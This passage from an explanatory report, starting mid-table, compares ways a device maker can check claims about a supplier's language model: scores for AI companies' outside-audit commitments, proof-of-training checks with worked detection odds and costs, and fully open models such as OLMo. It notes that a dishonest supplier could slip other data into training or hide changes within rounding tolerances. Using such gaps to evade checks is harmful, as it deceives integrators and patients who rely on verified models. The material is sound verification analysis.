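| Anthropic | Roughly annual reviews of whether it follows its procedures, not of the results | 75% |
| OpenAI | Outside validation of security controls and stress tests of safeguards | 50% |
| Cohere | Outside attempts to break into its systems or make its models misbehave | 25% |
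| Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | Mentions of outside expertise, without a commitment to independent audit | 10% each |

Anthropic's limit on its reviews matters because an outside reviewer could confirm that the company ran every test its policy required without asking whether the tests were any good. When Stelling and colleagues looked for outside verification that safeguards against misuse work, none of the 12 companies scored above 25%, and none promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. An integrator reading a favourable report therefore couldn't rule out that the company had removed the unfavourable parts.

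These scores measure what companies promise, and a company might allow more or less outside checking than its policy requires. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. Companies may have revised their policies since 2025, and some earlier revisions made commitments weaker or vaguer without a clear explanation.

A bigger limitation for the triage tool is that the policies deal with catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. An auditor could confirm that a company had followed its policy perfectly and learn nothing about missed heart attacks. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published policy, which makes the promises more credible but doesn't extend them to medical advice.

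### Proving what went into a model

An auditor who reads a supplier's training data still has to trust that the supplier used those data to train the model on sale. Researchers have been developing ways to prove it. One approach works roughly like this:

1. During training, the supplier regularly saves a copy of the weights. It also records which data it used between copies, in what order, and with what random settings.
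2. It immediately publishes a digital fingerprint of each record. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the data, but the supplier can't change the record later without the two failing to match.
3. After training, a checker chooses some of the intervals at random, repeats the training for each and compares the resulting weights with the saved copy.

Suppose a training run has 1,000 equal intervals, and the supplier secretly used other data in 10 of them. If the checker repeats s randomly chosen intervals, the chance of catching at least one of the 10 is approximately

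1 − (1 − s/1,000)¹⁰

Repeating 20 intervals would catch the supplier only about 18% of the time. For a 95% chance, the checker would have to repeat about 260 intervals, more than a quarter of the training run, which would cost about $26 million if the original run cost $100 million. Repeating a short fine-tuning stage in full would be cheaper. For the triage tool, that stage might be the most useful part to check, because the model could have learned to reassure people there.

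The comparison isn't exact, either, because rounding varies between computers. The checker has to accept small differences, and a dishonest supplier might hide something within them. In 2023 Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tested checks of this general kind on language models including GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Those models are tiny compared with the ones suppliers sell now.

Cryptography can also prove that every training step was correct without revealing the data or the weights. Kaizen, a system Abbaszadeh and colleagues presented in 2024, did this for an image-recognition network with 10 million weights. Checking a proof took about a tenth of a second, which would suit a small device maker. Producing it took about 15 minutes for each training step of 16 images. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and a large language model may have more than 10,000 times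 as many weights. Faster methods may follow, but in 2024 producing the proofs was far too slow for a commercial model.

Even a cheap and perfect proof would show only that particular data and a particular training program produced a particular set of weights. The proof would still be valid if the data included ratings that penalized the model for telling people to go to hospital. Someone would have to read the ratings to find the problem. An integrator using a hosted model would also need to know that the service was running the weights the proof covers.

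### Models released with their training data

The maker of the triage tool could avoid asking for records by choosing a model whose developer has published them. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, releases its OLMo models with the training data, the code, and copies of the weights from different stages of training. Most other models with downloadable weights come without their training data.

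With a model like this, an engineer at the device maker could search the data for questions from the medical exams the company wants to use, then measure the model's accuracy on the questions that don't appear there. If the developer had kept the data from before and after filtering, the engineer could count the pages that mention ectopic pregnancy in each set. They could also read a random sample of the ratings. The device maker could do all of this without a contract, regulator or auditor.

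Checking the training data would take some effort. Dolma, the collection behind the first OLMo model, contains about three trillion tokens, so an engineer would need search tools and a lot of storage. Reading samples also has limits. Machine learning researchers did only a little better than guessing when Ye and colleagues asked them which bad behaviour a dataset would cause.

An integrator may also be able to trace the process only as far as another company's model. For Tülu 3, a set of open models and training methods from 2024, the same institute used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write some of the training examples and to rate answers. Anyone can read those examples and ratings, but nobody outside OpenAI can examine how GPT-4o learned to produce them. If GPT-4o preferred reassuring answers, the Tülu 3 models might have learned the same preference, though the integrator would at least know which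 model to test for it.

Publishing the training data also doesn't prove that the developer used exactly those data. An integrator would have to either trust the developer or repeat part of the training. The full release helps because any university with enough computers can try to reproduce the model, and even one failed attempt would be public knowledge. This gives the device maker more reason for trust than a supplier's confidential assurance would, even if the device maker never repeats any training itself.

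The main drawback of fully open models is that they are usually weaker than the best commercial ones. Suppose the device maker tests both on its 2,000 emergency messages, and the open model misses 30 while the commercial one misses 4. The device maker might be able to use the open model's records to explain and correct some of the 30 misses, but until it does, the commercial model is safer for patients. If the two models missed about the same number, the records would be a good reason to choose the open one.

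### Claims and checks compared

| Route | What it reveals | Who vouches for it | Could the small device maker use it? | Claim or check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's publications | Test results and general information, usually little about data | The supplier | Yes, free of charge | Claim |
| EU documents for integrators | Base model, broad sources of data, general account of filtering | The supplier, under threat of fines | Yes, for models covered by the duty; it can also ask for more | Claim |
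| Contract or supply agreement | Whatever the supplier agrees to disclose | The supplier, which the device maker can sue | Mostly on standard terms | Claim, unless the contract gives real access |
| FDA master file | Possibly data origins, known failures and update commitments | The supplier, in a statement to the FDA | Only if the supplier files, and without seeing the contents | Claim that FDA reviewers can question |
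| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | That the company has a system for managing AI | A certification body | Yes | Check of the management system only |
| Independent audit | Depends on the level of access | The auditor | Yes, if someone else pays and the report is available | Check of whatever the auditor examined |
| Proof of training | That stated data and methods produced the weights | Whoever repeats the training, or a cryptographic proof | Not yet for a large commercial model | Check of the model's origin, not of its safety |
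| Model released with its data | Data, code and often the ratings | The developer, but anyone can look | Yes, with a capable engineer | Check of the contents; proving the origin means repeating some training |
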